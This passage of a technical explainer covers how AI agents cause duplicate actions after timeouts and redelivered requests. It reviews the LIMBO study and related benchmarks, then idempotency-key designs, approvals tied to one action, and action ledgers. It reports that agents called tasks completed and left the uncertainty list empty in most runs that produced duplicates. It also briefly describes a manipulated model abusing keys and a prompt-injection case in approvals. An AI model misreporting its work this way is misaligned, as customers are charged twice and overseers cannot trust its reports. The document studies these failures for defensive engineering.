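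LIMBO attaches one of twelve faults to a chosen write. Four are timeouts: the request never runs, it runs but the reply is lost, or it takes effect late, either 90 seconds after the agent sent it or somewhere between 40 seconds and two hours after. Two are HTTP 500 errors, one with the write done and one without. One fault stops a batch halfway, and one delivers a request twice. The last four are clear refusals, such as a rate limit. The agent can query most services, wait, or ask a simulated human operator, who answers truthfully after 15 simulated minutes. At the end, the agent writes a report in which it can list any operations it is unsure about.

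A ledger records every effect that happened, and the grading program counts duplicates from the ledger, not from the agent's report. A duplicate counts even if the agent later reverses it, because a customer who gets a refund for a double charge was still charged twice.

Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models. Six were frontier models (roughly, the strongest available): GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. Two were weaker models, GPT-5.4 mini and Microsoft's MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. The ninth, GPT-4.1, completed only 87% of its planned main runs, so Li left it out of the combined figures. The table shows the share of runs with a duplicate after the fault occurred.

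| What happened to the write | Frontier models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply was lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| It took effect, but the service returned a 500 error | 8% | 47% |
| It took effect 90 seconds after it was sent | 56% | 70–71% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 75% |

Better models almost eliminate duplicates in the first row but barely reduce them in the last. The duplicate rate after redelivery is below 100% only because some writes are idempotent or accept a key the agent sent. When the request had never run, agents completed the task 99% of the time, so checking rarely kept them from retrying when they needed to.

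Models differed widely on late commits, which the combined figure does not show. GPT-6 Astra created duplicates in 25% of late-commit runs and Grok 4.7 in 72%. In the LinkedIn task where Claude posted a duplicate, Astra asked the operator instead of posting again, and the announcement appeared once. Astra's rate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 13% to 42%, because the runs share only twelve templates.

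Li also estimated how much of the explained variation in duplicates came from the model and from the contract, meaning what the service promises about keys and queries. The model accounted for 53% and the contract for 30% where a read-back could show whether a request had succeeded. For late commits and redelivery, the model accounted for 8% and the contract for 81%. The 8% probably understates what a good model can do about late commits, because it also covers redelivery, where models can hardly differ.

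Waiting did not prevent duplicates when the agent eventually retried. In 123 late-commit runs, the agent waited at least a minute before sending the request again, and all 123 produced a duplicate. Nearly all of these runs involved services where new writes take time to appear in queries. For example, the simulated mail service can take two minutes to show a sent email, so an email sent at 90 seconds may not appear until 210 seconds. An agent that gets a timeout at 30 seconds and waits the documented two minutes will check at 150 seconds, find nothing and send the email again. The agent counts the two minutes from the timeout, but the lag starts when the email is actually sent, and the agent can't know when that is.

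Agents created fewer duplicates when they couldn't check at all. Frontier models created duplicates in 28% of runs when an up-to-date query was available, 31% when the query lagged and 13% when there was no query. They relied on the query when they had one, and asked the operator 87% of the time when they didn't. The comparison is narrow because only one simulated platform had no way to look up posts. A real manager may also be slower to respond or less well informed than Li's operator.

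Li then changed the services so that every non-idempotent write accepted an idempotency key, and described the new option to the agents. Across four of the models, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%, with no other change. For late commits it fell from 61% to 9%, and for redelivery from 74% to 7%. Agents used the keys in 98% of runs without extra code to enforce this.

All of these rates depend on a fault that Li injected, so they don't show how often real requests arrive late. A shop therefore can't use the 56% to predict how many double refunds it will make. LIMBO's services are simulated, the preprint has a single author, and Li promises to release the code and data only upon publication. Li also added several analyses after preregistration (fixing hypotheses and methods before seeing results). These include the test with keys on every write, the separate estimates for faults that a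 read-back can and can't settle, and the experiments on waiting and on the "exactly once" instruction. In the preregistered estimate, which pooled all the faults, the model accounted for 9% of the explained variation, the contract for 36%, and the type of fault for most of the rest.

### What other experiments add

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026, preprint) tested how agents recover from faults at different moments in a change. It counts a recovery only if the agent finishes the task without duplicates, and only among trials where the agent could do the task when there was no fault. The figures below cover four workflows, run with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2.

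| When the fault struck | Recovery when retrying at once | Recovery when checking first |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change began | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before the reply arrived | 43% | 75% |

The last row supports Li's finding that checking helps when only the reply is lost. In the middle row, all of the 26% came from one workflow, a cloud deployment, where the check found the new service already running and the agent only had to switch traffic over to it. The other three workflows never recovered. In one, a leftover lock file blocked further work in Git, a version-control program, and in another, the query couldn't detect a half-finished upload. A check is useful only if it can detect the partial change and the agent can complete or repair it. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) studies how agents can recover from such interruptions.

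In these four workflows, sending keys barely improved on retrying immediately, but none of the four services acted on the keys. When Sah and colleagues gave all twelve of their test workflows working keys, recovery after a lost reply rose from 33% to 97%, with no duplicates. They added the check-first method after the main study, and none of their tests included a late commit, so the 75% is probably close to a best case for checking.

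Sun's 2026 preprint *Did It Happen?* addresses the same question with 81 software-engineering templates, comparing identical timeouts in which the action did or did not take effect. Li reports that its five models retried blindly about half the time when they had neither a status query nor a stable key. Li's frontier models did much better after a lost reply, perhaps partly because they could usually check the outcome and could always ask an operator.

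*IdempotencyBench*, by Gopnal Swamy, also counts duplicates with a hidden ledger. Li reports that its results come from scripted agents, which follow a fixed program instead of using a language model. Gopnal Swamy uses these results to argue that whether an agent acts exactly once depends on the software that executes its calls, not on prompts. The results can show the effects of different retry rules, but not how a real model would respond to a better prompt.

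### Retries that the model never sees

Checking can only work if the model learns that something went wrong. Li tested a client library that automatically resent a request up to three times after a timeout, a server error or a rate limit, as many libraries do by default. With this library, the share of faulted runs that completed the task with no duplicates (exactly-once success) fell from 72% to 50% across four models.

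The strongest models fell the most, GPT-6 Sol from 79% to 51% and Claude Opus 5.5 from 77% to 51%, which left them about level with MAI-Code-1.1-Flash at 48%. The library had already repeated the write before any of them could check. An operator who wants to rely on the model's judgement therefore has to turn off automatic retries for every write that isn't idempotent or protected by a key.

This had a bigger effect than the choice of harness. Li ran the same models in GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and OpenAI's Codex CLI, and duplicate rates were 27% to 30%, compared with 26% in a minimal loop.

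The model also can't see redelivery, but no setting on the caller's side can turn it off. Li tested a hypothetical client that knew about every request in flight and blocked any unnecessary retry, to find the limit of what client software could achieve. It reached only 87% exactly-once success with the original services. Nearly all of its remaining duplicates came from redelivered writes without keys.

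### How long the agent would have to wait

Li's proof still lets an agent rely on checking in one case, when no request can stay in flight longer than a known time Δ. The agent can then wait until *t*₀ + Δ + λ before it checks. By then any late request has landed and become visible, so an empty result means that the write did not happen. This adds a delay of Δ + λ after each ambiguous write. A bigger problem, according to Li, is that few APIs document such a limit.

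Li tested this with code that held back any repeated write until the waiting time had passed, then checked whether the original had gone through. The success figures are for writes that took effect exactly once after a late commit, first with a fixed 90-second delay and then with delays ranging from 40 seconds to two hours.

| Rule | Success, fixed delay | Success, varying delay | Average simulated time per run, varying delay |
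|---|---|---|---|
| No waiting rule | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 15 minutes | Not tested | 71% | 14.3 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| No waiting, keys on every write | 91% | 92% | 0.9 minutes |

When the delay was short and fixed, waiting two minutes prevented duplicates better than idempotency keys did as the agents used them. Runs averaged 3.8 minutes with the waiting rule and 2.9 without it, which is a short extra wait for a refund. If a payment company promised to finish or drop every request within two minutes, waiting would be a good remedy.

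When delays varied, even waiting an hour did worse than using keys and took about 50 times as long. An hour covered only 82% of the delays. The exact percentages depend on the range of delays Li chose, but a waiting rule will always miss some requests if delays have no upper limit. Even software that knew exactly when each request would land needed 19.5 minutes per run to reach 99%, because it still had to wait for the slow requests.

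### What makes a model more or less careful

Whether a model checks before retrying depends on what it reads, unlike a rule in code, which runs the same way every time. When Li removed the closing sentence that asked for each action to happen exactly once, the duplicate rate after faults that a read-back could settle rose from 12% to 22%. It rose from 29% to 51% for the weaker models and from 4% to 7% for the frontier models. For late commits, the rate rose from 58% to 71%. Most people who ask an agent to refund a customer won't think to add "exactly once", so the main LIMBO figures probably understate how often everyday instructions lead to duplicates.

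Tool descriptions also affected duplicates, which rose from 22% to 34% when Li removed the statements about how up to date each query's results were. Adding a warning that a write was not idempotent didn't help. Five sentences of general advice on handling timeouts raised MAI-Code-1.1-Flash's exactly-once success rate from 59% to 67%, but didn't help the two strongest models in that test. Li also found no sign that agents took more care when a mistake was permanent. They repeated irreversible writes, such as emails, without checking in 9.6% of runs and reversible ones in 6.3%, but the difference was too uncertain to count as a real effect.

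The order of options in a prompt can change a model's decision, even though it has no bearing on whether the customer has been paid. Liu and colleagues showed models a timeout and an empty read-back, gave them no idempotency key, and asked them to choose between retrying, waiting, stopping and leaving the outcome unresolved. When prompts labelled the evidence as weak, GPT-5.6 Terra chose to retry in 139 of 144 cases if that option came later in the list and in 38 of 48 if it came first. The corresponding counts for GPT-5.4 were 112 of 144 and 27 of 48. The effect came mainly from two of the four tasks, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that either order is better.

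A model that answers one question cautiously may still create duplicates over a whole task. In a related test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol left the matter unresolved in all 128 decisions. In LIMBO, where it could make up to 40 tool calls, the same model created duplicates in 65% of late-commit runs. The results aren't directly comparable because the tasks and settings differed, but a longer run gives a model more chances to write again.

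Adding a safety layer can also make a model less careful. Li tested a guard, a wrapper that checked before any repeat, added keys where services accepted them, and blocked repeats it couldn't check. When an outcome was unknown, the guard added a note telling the model so and saying that it would check before any identical retry. The guard raised MAI-Code-1.1-Flash's exactly-once success from 59% to 76%, but with GPT-6 Sol, duplicates after late commits rose from 50% to 71%. With the guard, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator in only 3% of those runs, down from 12%, and usually checked and retried instead, though the guard's check was no better than the model's own at detecting late requests.

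Li concludes that promising a check made the model less cautious. The change in behaviour fits that explanation, but Li didn't test it directly. Li tried removing the note only with the two models that the guard helped most, and removing it made no difference to them. Li's advice to attach keys silently, or to state that an outcome is uncertain without promising to resolve it, seems sensible in any case.

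### What the agent reports afterwards

A duplicate would matter less if the agent reported it, since the shop could then ask for its money back. But in 90% of the 1,279 runs that produced a duplicate in Li's main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed. In 80%, it also left its list of uncertain operations empty.

Some of these reports were reasonable mistakes, since a redelivery gives the agent no sign of trouble. After a late commit, however, the agent has seen a timeout and retried, so it could at least mention that the first request might still arrive. In the shop, the manager and the customer would both read about a single 40-dollar refund. Somebody would find the second refund only by opening the order again after the late request had gone through.

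## Who should create the key, and how can it tell a retry from a new request?

A customer asks the shop's agent to email her two 10-dollar gift cards so she can print one for each of her nephews. The agent sends two identical requests to the gift card service. If she had asked for one card and the agent had retried after a timeout, the two requests would also have been identical, but the service should send only one card. The service relies on the caller's keys to distinguish these cases.

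Three cases are enough to test a method of making keys. Two of them are retries in which the server carried out the first request and only the reply was lost.

- Plain retry: the request times out, and the agent or the software around it sends the same request again.
- Two cards: the customer wants two cards with the same amount, address and message.
- Reworded retry: the request times out, and the model's new tool call changes the message from "Happy birthday" to "Happy birthday!"

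Both retries need the original key, and the two cards need different keys. A formula that uses only the content of the request can't handle both the plain retry and the two cards, because in each case the content is identical and the formula produces matching keys. Telling the cases apart requires other information, such as the time, the agent's place in a task, or a record of what the agent is trying to do.

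The table shows how many cards the customer receives under each method.

| How the key is made | Plain retry | Two cards | Reworded retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random value, stored once per action | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Hash of the workflow, task type and request | 1 | 1 (wrong) | 2 (wrong) |
| Hash with a time bucket | 1, or 2 (wrong) if the bucket changes | 2, or 1 (wrong) in the same bucket | 2 (wrong) |
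| Hash of sender and bytes, 30-second window | 1, or 2 (wrong) after 30 seconds | 2, or 1 (wrong) within 30 seconds | 2 (wrong) |
| Position in a workflow | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Action identifier hashed with the request | 1 | 2 | 2 (wrong), unless the service also checks the identifier |

The rows for the stored value, the position and the action identifier apply only if the software has already matched the retry to the original action, which can be the hardest part.

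### Keys computed from the request

AWS's guidance for people who build agents, *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns*, recommends making the key by hashing the workflow's identifier, the type of task and the body of the request. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same code, and even a tiny change gives a different one. A program can therefore recompute the key after a crash, even if it never saved the key.

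The same guidance correctly warns against random identifiers and timestamps generated at retry time, because they give the retry a new key. The problem is when the code generates the value, so a random value works if the code creates and saves it before the first attempt. AWS's general advice for API clients is to send a token and repeat it with every retry.

The hash fails with the two cards because both requests have the same workflow, task type and body. The service returns the first card's confirmation again, and the agent tells the customer that both cards are on their way. Featonby's customer who wanted two identical servers would get only one, for the same reason.

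It also fails with the reworded retry, where one exclamation mark produces a new key and a second card. *Exactly-Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself*, a tianpan.co blog post for developers, explains that this matters more with agents because an ordinary program resends a saved request, while a model reads the timeout error and writes a new tool call. The model may reword a message, round a number differently or add a field it left out before.

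One remedy is to hash only selected fields. AWS's Powertools library supports this, and *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a preprint about interfaces for business agents, has each tool list the fields that make up its key. In that design, a repeat gets the stored result if it arrives within a set window, 24 hours by default. If the shop selects the recipient and the amount but leaves out the message, the reworded retry gets the original key. However, leaving out fields also merges more requests that should stay separate. Two cards for the same recipient and amount, one saying "Happy birthday, Tom" and the other "Happy birthday, Leo", would now share a key, though the full hash would have given them different ones.

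Selected fields work much better if they identify what the action applies to. Suppose the shop gives every item in an order its own number and makes each refund key from the order and item numbers. Two subagents that find the same broken mug will then produce the same key, and a second broken mug will get a different one. This works for refunds, but a gift card has no such number until somebody assigns one.

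### Adding the time

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues add the time to the hash:

*k* = hash(agent ID, action type, payload, time bucket).

The payload is the content of the request, and a time bucket is a fixed block of time on the clock. If each bucket lasts one minute, a request at 12:00:59 falls in the 12:00 bucket and a retry at 12:01:02 falls in the 12:01 bucket. The retry gets a different key, so the customer receives a second card. But if she wants two cards and the agent requests them at 12:01:02 and 12:01:40, both requests have the same key and she receives only one card.

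A longer bucket makes a retry less likely to get a new key, but makes a new request more likely to be mistaken for a retry. If first attempts are spread evenly over time, a retry *d* seconds later falls in a new bucket with probability *d*/*w*, where *w* is the bucket's length in seconds and *d* ≤ *w*. With one-minute buckets, half of the retries made after 30 seconds get a new key. With one-hour buckets, fewer than 1% do, but nobody can receive two identical cards in the same hour.

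The wrapper that Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested avoids this problem for its own retries because it sends the same key with every attempt. The bucket matters when the model or a restarted harness repeats the whole call and the code recomputes the key.

Yin uses a window that starts when a request arrives instead of at the turn of the minute. The wallet system hashes the sender's identity and the exact bytes of each incoming request. If the same request arrives again within 30 seconds, the system returns its recorded response and does nothing more. That would have caught the duplicate webhook, which arrived after eight seconds.

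Yin designed the window for redelivered requests, whose bytes don't change, and acknowledges that it misses requests with the same meaning but different bytes. The window would be a poor way to identify an agent's outgoing actions. A client library with a 30-second timeout would usually retry just after the window closed, and two gift cards requested ten seconds apart would be treated as one request. Any copy that arrives after the window closes starts a new session, so Yin calls the window's length a safety parameter.

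### Keys attached to an action

The stored random value is the simplest method that can handle all three cases. Before the first attempt, the code generates a value, saves it with the request and reuses it for every retry. The two gift cards have separate records, so they get different keys.

A reworded retry keeps its original key, but the service may detect that the parameters have changed. AWS's *Ensuring idempotency in Amazon EC2 API requests* says that, for its rented servers, such a call either succeeds without doing anything more or fails with a mismatch error, so no duplicate is created. The code can avoid the mismatch by resending the saved request instead of the model's reworded version.

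However, the code has to match each retry to the saved action. The client library can do this easily for its own retries because it still has the original request. Retries by the model are harder to match because they look like any other tool call. If the harness generates a random key for every tool call, the model's retry will get a new key.

tianpan.co recommends making the key from the action's position in a workflow, for example `run-17:step-4:send_gift_card`. Rewording can't change this key, and two cards at steps 4 and 5 get different ones. It works well if a program or a saved plan fixes the steps in advance, but many agents choose each step as they go. If the harness simply numbers the tool calls, the original request might be call 4 and the model's retry call 5, which brings back the duplicate. A step that repeats for several customers also needs the customer in the key, or only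 the first will get a card.

Position keys also fail when the agent decides to do the same thing at two different steps. The post suggests comparing the meaning of each tool call with that of recent ones and asking for confirmation when a similarity score passes about 0.85 or 0.9. It doesn't test these thresholds, and two intended gift cards would score as identical, so a high score is only a reason to ask, not proof of an unintended duplicate. A redelivered webhook causes a similar problem because it can start a second run with a new number, so the run's number has to come from the webhook itself.

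In Xu's design, the runtime, which is the software that executes the agent's actions, assigns each action an identifier and creates the key by hashing that identifier with a digest of the payload. The payload is in a standard form, so the order of its fields makes no difference. The two cards get different identifiers. But the added exclamation mark still changes the digest and therefore the key, even though the identifier is the same.

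Xu's simulated service also stores the action's scope and checks for conflicting payloads, which might catch the reworded retry. A service that only looked for matching keys would send another card. The experiment can't show whether Xu's service would catch it, because Xu replayed saved model responses and never had a model write its own retry. If a service already checks for changed parameters, the identifier alone is a better key, since a reworded retry then causes an error at worst.

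### How well models manage their own keys

A model has one advantage over the code around it because it can tell from the customer's email that she wants two cards. It could give the two requests the keys `birthday-card-1` and `birthday-card-2`. In one of Li's runs, Claude Opus 5.5 used the key `lumen-7.11.2-announce-mastodon`, made from the product, version, purpose and platform. The model could probably reconstruct a key like that even after rewording the post. But a descriptive key can be too general. If a model named a refund after its order, refunds for two broken mugs in the same order would share a key.

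Models usually remember to use keys, with a rate of 98% in LIMBO's test where every write accepted one. With the original services, the frontier models sent a key in 98% of the runs where they could, and the weaker models in 85%. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result for model-made keys. It created duplicates in 35% to 37% of runs with the original services, depending on the harness. When every write accepted a key, it created duplicates in 0% of runs in all four harnesses, with no extra code to manage the keys.

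Li also broke down the retries after late commits in the tests where every write accepted a key.

| Key on the retry | Number of retries | Share that created a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| The original key | 432 | 0% |
| The first attempt had no key | 56 | 68% |
| A different key from the first attempt | 2 | 100% |

About 40 of the 490 retries created a duplicate. One way an agent changed its key was to add `-retry1` to the end, which makes the service treat the retry as a new action.

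The missing keys don't necessarily contradict the high rate of use, which may include agents that added a key only when they retried, too late to protect the first attempt. Two retries are far too few to show how often models change their keys.

Liu and colleagues tested whether a model would keep using the right key when shown another. Each prompt described a timeout and included the original key, with a note that the service would honour it for 24 hours. Some also included an invalid key with one of three labels. GPT-5.6 Luna made 40 decisions with each version of the prompt.

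| Label on the invalid key | Retried with the original key | Retried with the invalid key | Did not retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| No invalid key shown | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |

Three more phrasings of each label gave a similar pattern, with 27 correct retries out of 120 for the "recovery key" group and 113 out of 120 for the neutral one. The labels also affected whether Luna retried at all. Luna never used the key labelled "unrelated", but it often gave up on a safe retry after seeing that label.

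GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose the original key in all 40 decisions under every label, so not all current models have this weakness. The preprint covers only four tasks, with the models' reasoning turned off, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that stray keys are common. But an agent that reads tool logs could easily come across a key from another action. If code looks up the key in a database instead, the labels around it have no effect.

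### What a better model would not fix

The client library's hidden retries would be a problem even if the model never mixed up its keys. The library can repeat a key on every attempt if the model includes one in its tool call, but if the model omits it, nothing protects those retries from being processed as new requests.

A model also has access to its keys only until trimming or a crash removes them from its context. To retry the request, a new session would then have to generate exactly the same key. Subagents have a similar problem, since one can't access a key that another generated unless shared software passes it on.

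A manipulated model that controls the keys can cause harm in two ways. It can reuse an old key to block a new action, since the service then reports success without doing anything more, as AWS's *Ensuring idempotency* explains for Amazon's container service. It can also create a new key for every repeat, and the service will treat ten cards as ten separate orders, because a key only limits how many times one action happens and doesn't limit how many actions the model can start.

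But code-made keys don't automatically work better. When Li added the guard to the test with keys on every write, duplicates fell from 7% to 0% after redelivery, but only from 9% to 7% after late commits. This is probably because a guard that supplies missing keys doesn't necessarily stop the model from changing an existing one. Li therefore recommends that the harness pin one key to each intended action and replace any other key the model supplies on a retry. This recommendation follows from the 432 successful retries, but Li did not test it as a separate rule.

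### Letting code make the key and the model name the action

It is better for trusted code to create and store every key, while the model or the user can indicate that an action is new. The model's tool has no field for a key, but it has an optional field where the model can give a reason for repeating an action. The steps below show one simple way to do this for services that accept keys.

```
request_action(task, tool, args, reason_for_repeat):
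    earlier = find_match(task, tool, args)
    if earlier is unresolved:
        return resend(earlier.args, earlier.key)
    if earlier is complete and no reason_for_repeat:
        return "already done", earlier.result
    if earlier is complete:
        ask the user or apply a rule; stop if refused

    action = save(tool, args, key = new_random_value())
    return send(action.args, action.key)
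```

The `find_match` step compares only important fields, such as the recipient and the amount. When the model retries after a timeout, even with different wording, this step finds the unresolved card, and the code resends the saved request with the saved key. If the model requests a second card while the first is unresolved, the code resolves the first before processing the new request, so a retry mislabeled as a new action can't create a duplicate while the outcome is unknown. The search and the save must also happen as one indivisible step, like the service's own check for a key.

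If the code records the customer's two cards at the start as "card 1 of 2" and "card 2 of 2", each with its own key, it can handle both without an extra question. A third request has no record to use. The code can also pass a record and its key to a subagent. AWS similarly recommends giving each subtask the parent's key or one derived from it.

A programmer still has to decide in advance what counts as a match. `find_match` will miss reworded retries if it compares too many fields, while comparing too few leads to unnecessary questions or a false report that a newly requested card has already been sent. But an operator can test these rules on old orders and get the same answer every time, which is much harder with a model.

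### Tying an approval to one action

When the design above asks a person, the answer needs to apply to one particular action. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the example of a user, Alice, who approves an email reply. If she approves only the next use of the "send" tool, text planted by an attacker can make the agent send private data first. That call uses up the approval, so the agent can no longer send her real reply. If she approves the exact content, a call prompted by the planted text goes through only if it sends the same reply.

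Payment law already contains a version of this rule. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) points out that European rules for remote payments link the approval code to the amount and the payee, so changing either one invalidates the code. In the paper's own design for agents, the user's phone signs a digest of the full tool call. The approval also contains an expiry time and a nonce, a random value that prevents reuse. A separate gateway then runs the stored call, not a new one from the agent.

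Many existing agent runtimes let a call change after it has been approved. Kodathala and colleagues could measure this in eight runtimes, and four allowed it, for example through the program that resumed the run or through the run's saved history.

Single-use approvals can make a retry look like a new request. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing rules about what agents may do, issues a permit for one exact call and counts it as used even if the tool fails. That is sensible for security, but a timeout may then require another approval. The manager would see a second request for the same 10-dollar card and couldn't tell whether it was a retry. If she approved it and the harness created a new key, the customer could receive two cards.

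The solution is to approve the action and not the individual request. The code can include the idempotency key in the digest that the manager approves:

*D* = hash(key, tool, exact arguments, account, expiry time).

Any retry with the same key and arguments matches *D*, so it needs no new approval, and the service won't carry it out twice. Changing the amount or creating a new key for a second card changes *D*. If the key is random and the code creates it only once per action, it can also serve as the nonce.

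The manager needs a clear description from trusted code, such as "second 10-dollar card to this address; first card sent at 12:01", and doesn't need to read the key itself. Kodathala and colleagues tested such descriptions on 15 language models acting as approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks when they saw the agent's own description and 98% when trusted code generated it. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The study had no human approvers, so it doesn't show how often a busy manager would notice the word "second".

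The code that checks approvals can also have bugs, even when the rule it enforces is sound. In Yin's system, the first call to a payment tool shows a preview, and a second call with `confirm` set to true carries it out. Some client software sent "false" as text. Python counts any non-empty text as true, so the system treated an unconfirmed call as confirmed. Yin had to change every payment tool to read the text correctly.

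### What code cannot decide

Yin proves a guarantee for the wallet system, provided that its checks work correctly. Let τ be the transaction that the user sees in the preview, and let *E* be the collection of transactions that actually happen during one session. Then

*E* = ∅ or *E* = {τ}.

Either nothing happens, or the exact transaction in the preview happens once. The guarantee doesn't mean that the user wanted that transaction. Yin argues that no software layer around the model can decide whether a transaction matches a request in ordinary language. For example, a user who asks to "move my stables somewhere safer" hasn't specified which stablecoins (tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar) to move, or where, so the right response is to ask.

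The guarantee is weaker when the agent runs without a person watching. Suppose a user asks it to send one unit of a currency, and the model prepares a transfer of ten. If the agent has permission to make transfers, the transfer of ten goes through exactly once. The guarantee also covers each session separately, so two sessions could each correctly send one gift card when the customer wanted only one.

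Sometimes the request itself is ambiguous. If the customer writes "Please send the gift card" the next morning, she may not have found yesterday's email, or she may want a third card. The code can show the agent that two cards went out yesterday, and the shop can set a rule for small amounts. But only the customer knows which she meant, so the agent should ask her before the code creates another key.

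## What must be recorded so that an interrupted action can be finished?

Suppose the shop's server loses power just after the harness sends the request for the 40-dollar refund. The request carried an idempotency key, so the payment company will make at most one refund for it. But after the restart, the shop still has to tell the customer whether her money is coming, and it can't learn that from the key. If the only copy of the key was in the server's memory, the harness also can't repeat the request safely.

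Preventing duplicates and finding out what happened are separate jobs. To finish interrupted actions, trusted code needs an action ledger, which holds a record of each logical action. The code writes the record before it sends the request and updates it afterwards. The record must be durable, meaning that it survives a crash, so the code must wait for the disk to confirm each write before continuing.

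### The life cycle of a ledger entry

The entry for the refund holds the exact request, the account, the idempotency key, the time of the first attempt and the current state. It goes through five steps, and the last happens only after an interruption.

1. **Reserve.** The code checks that the agent may make the refund, then saves the request and its key. It has sent nothing yet.
2. **Mark in flight.** The code changes the state to "in flight" and waits for the disk.
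3. **Send.** The request goes to the payment company.
4. **Record the result.** The code saves the confirmation number and changes the state to "complete", or saves a clear refusal as "failed".
5. **Reconcile.** After a crash, the code finds every unfinished entry and compares it with the payment company's own records.

The code writes the entry before it sends the refund because a crash between those steps in the opposite order would leave a refund that the shop has no record of. When the entry is written first, a crash between the steps can only leave an entry for a refund that never went out, which the code can find and check.

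| When the process dies | State on disk | What recovery does |
|---|---|---|
| Before reserving | No entry | Starts the action from the beginning |
| After reserving | Reserved | Sends the saved request or cancels it, since nothing went out |
| After marking, before sending | In flight | Treats the outcome as ambiguous |
| After sending, before the reply | In flight | Treats the outcome as ambiguous |
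| After the reply, before recording it | In flight | Treats the outcome as ambiguous |
| After recording the result | Complete | Returns the saved result and sends nothing |

The three "in flight" rows leave identical entries, although the refund was never sent in one and went through in another. Recovery therefore needs evidence from outside the ledger. If the key is still valid, the code can repeat the saved request and get the original answer. Otherwise, it has to query the payment company. The runtime in Xu's study classifies the evidence as an observed effect, an observed absence of an effect, or "unknown", and leaves unknown actions unresolved. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for running agents like processes in an operating system, follows the same rule and blocks automatic replay until the evidence is sufficient. An observed absence is conclusive only if the original request can no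 longer arrive.

Recovery can crash too, so each of its steps must be safe to repeat. Two recovery processes may also start at once, so each must claim an entry atomically before working on it.

The state in the ledger should also determine what the model reads. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that stores the belief "order placed" before the database has confirmed the order. If the database then aborts the order, the agent keeps working from a false belief. In the paper's design, the database saves a receipt in the same transaction as the order, and the agent may adopt the belief only once the receipt exists. A shop can't share a transaction with a payment company, but it can wait for the confirmation number. Until then, the harness should tell the model that the outcome is unknown.

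### Xu's fault-injection study

In November 2026, Xu measured how much each part of such a runtime contributes. The full version checks authority before it sends anything, keeps a ledger, gives each action a stable identity that the target service uses to suppress repeats, reconciles after a crash, and seals its evidence against tampering. Xu compared it with three simpler runtimes, none of which reserved actions or suppressed repeats, and with three ablations, each the full version with one part removed.

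The faults fell into ten classes:

- invalid authority
- a crash after the reservation
- a crash in flight, before the effect
- a lost or delayed response after the effect
- a crash after the effect but before the ledger entry was complete
- an error while saving evidence
- an error while completing the ledger entry
- a pause or hard stop
- a replayed or duplicated request
- tampering with evidence

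Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux, including 4,000 on each without a fault. The target was a small simulated service that could add an alert, update a ticket, or move a case between states. A separate database recorded every effect, so the count of duplicates didn't depend on the runtime's own ledger. The counts below were the same on both platforms.

| Runtime | Repeated effects | Effects with no finished ledger entry | Ambiguous after a post-effect crash |
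|---|---|---|---|
| Each simpler version | 117 of 200 | 100 of 100 | 34 of 100 |
| Full, without the ledger steps | 0 of 300 | 170 of 170 | 0 of 100 |
| Full, without reconciliation | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Full | 0 of 200 | 0 of 170 | 0 of 100 |

The two jobs are most clearly separate in the third row, where the runtime ran without reconciliation. It never duplicated an effect, but it couldn't determine whether any of the 100 interrupted actions had taken place. The simpler runtimes left fewer outcomes ambiguous, probably because they sent the action again and accepted the second response.

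The version without the ledger steps avoided duplicates because the target still suppressed repeats, but it recovered in only 200 of 300 trials, while the full version recovered in all 300. The test removed four related features together, including the reservation and the "in flight" mark, so it can't show which of them mattered.

Xu couldn't confirm that the lost-response fault had occurred in the original trials, so those results don't count towards the 200. Xu planned a second round after seeing the first results, and it fixed the problem. Each simpler runtime repeated the effect in 66 of 100 trials, and the full runtime repeated it in none. Without reconciliation, every outcome Xu observed was again ambiguous.

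With these safeguards, the full runtime ran at about one-seventh of the speed of the simplest one. On Linux, the full runtime completed about 42 operations per second and the simplest about 319. On Windows, with writes going to an external USB drive, the rates were 3 and 21. The full runtime also did not mark an action complete without saved evidence. When Xu made evidence writes fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved, including some whose effect had happened exactly once. An operator therefore has to decide in advance whether actions such as refunds should stop when evidence can't be saved, for example because the disk is full.

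A ledger probably doesn't normally slow a runtime to one-seventh of its speed, however. Xu didn't measure how much of the slowdown came from each safeguard. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026), a preprint about stopping agents from reusing permissions, reports an average of 0.92 milliseconds for its durable issue, prepare and commit steps, and 4,650 operations per second with eight workers. Its ledger does a different job, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that durable records can add much less delay. Even the delay in Xu's slower runtime would often go unnoticed beside a model call that takes seconds.

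The study's 15,026 trials reused just 96 saved model responses from 24 constructed cases, which contained only 42 distinct actions. No model ran during the trials. The two platforms ran the same code on the same inputs, so they aren't independent tests. Xu built both the runtime and the target, and the study is a single-author preprint without peer review or public code. A later revision with more authors is under submission to a journal. The results can't be used to predict failure rates in a real shop. But the main contrast follows from the design and would be hard to avoid in any system, because a runtime can't determine the outcome of a request if it neither resends the request nor checks its status.

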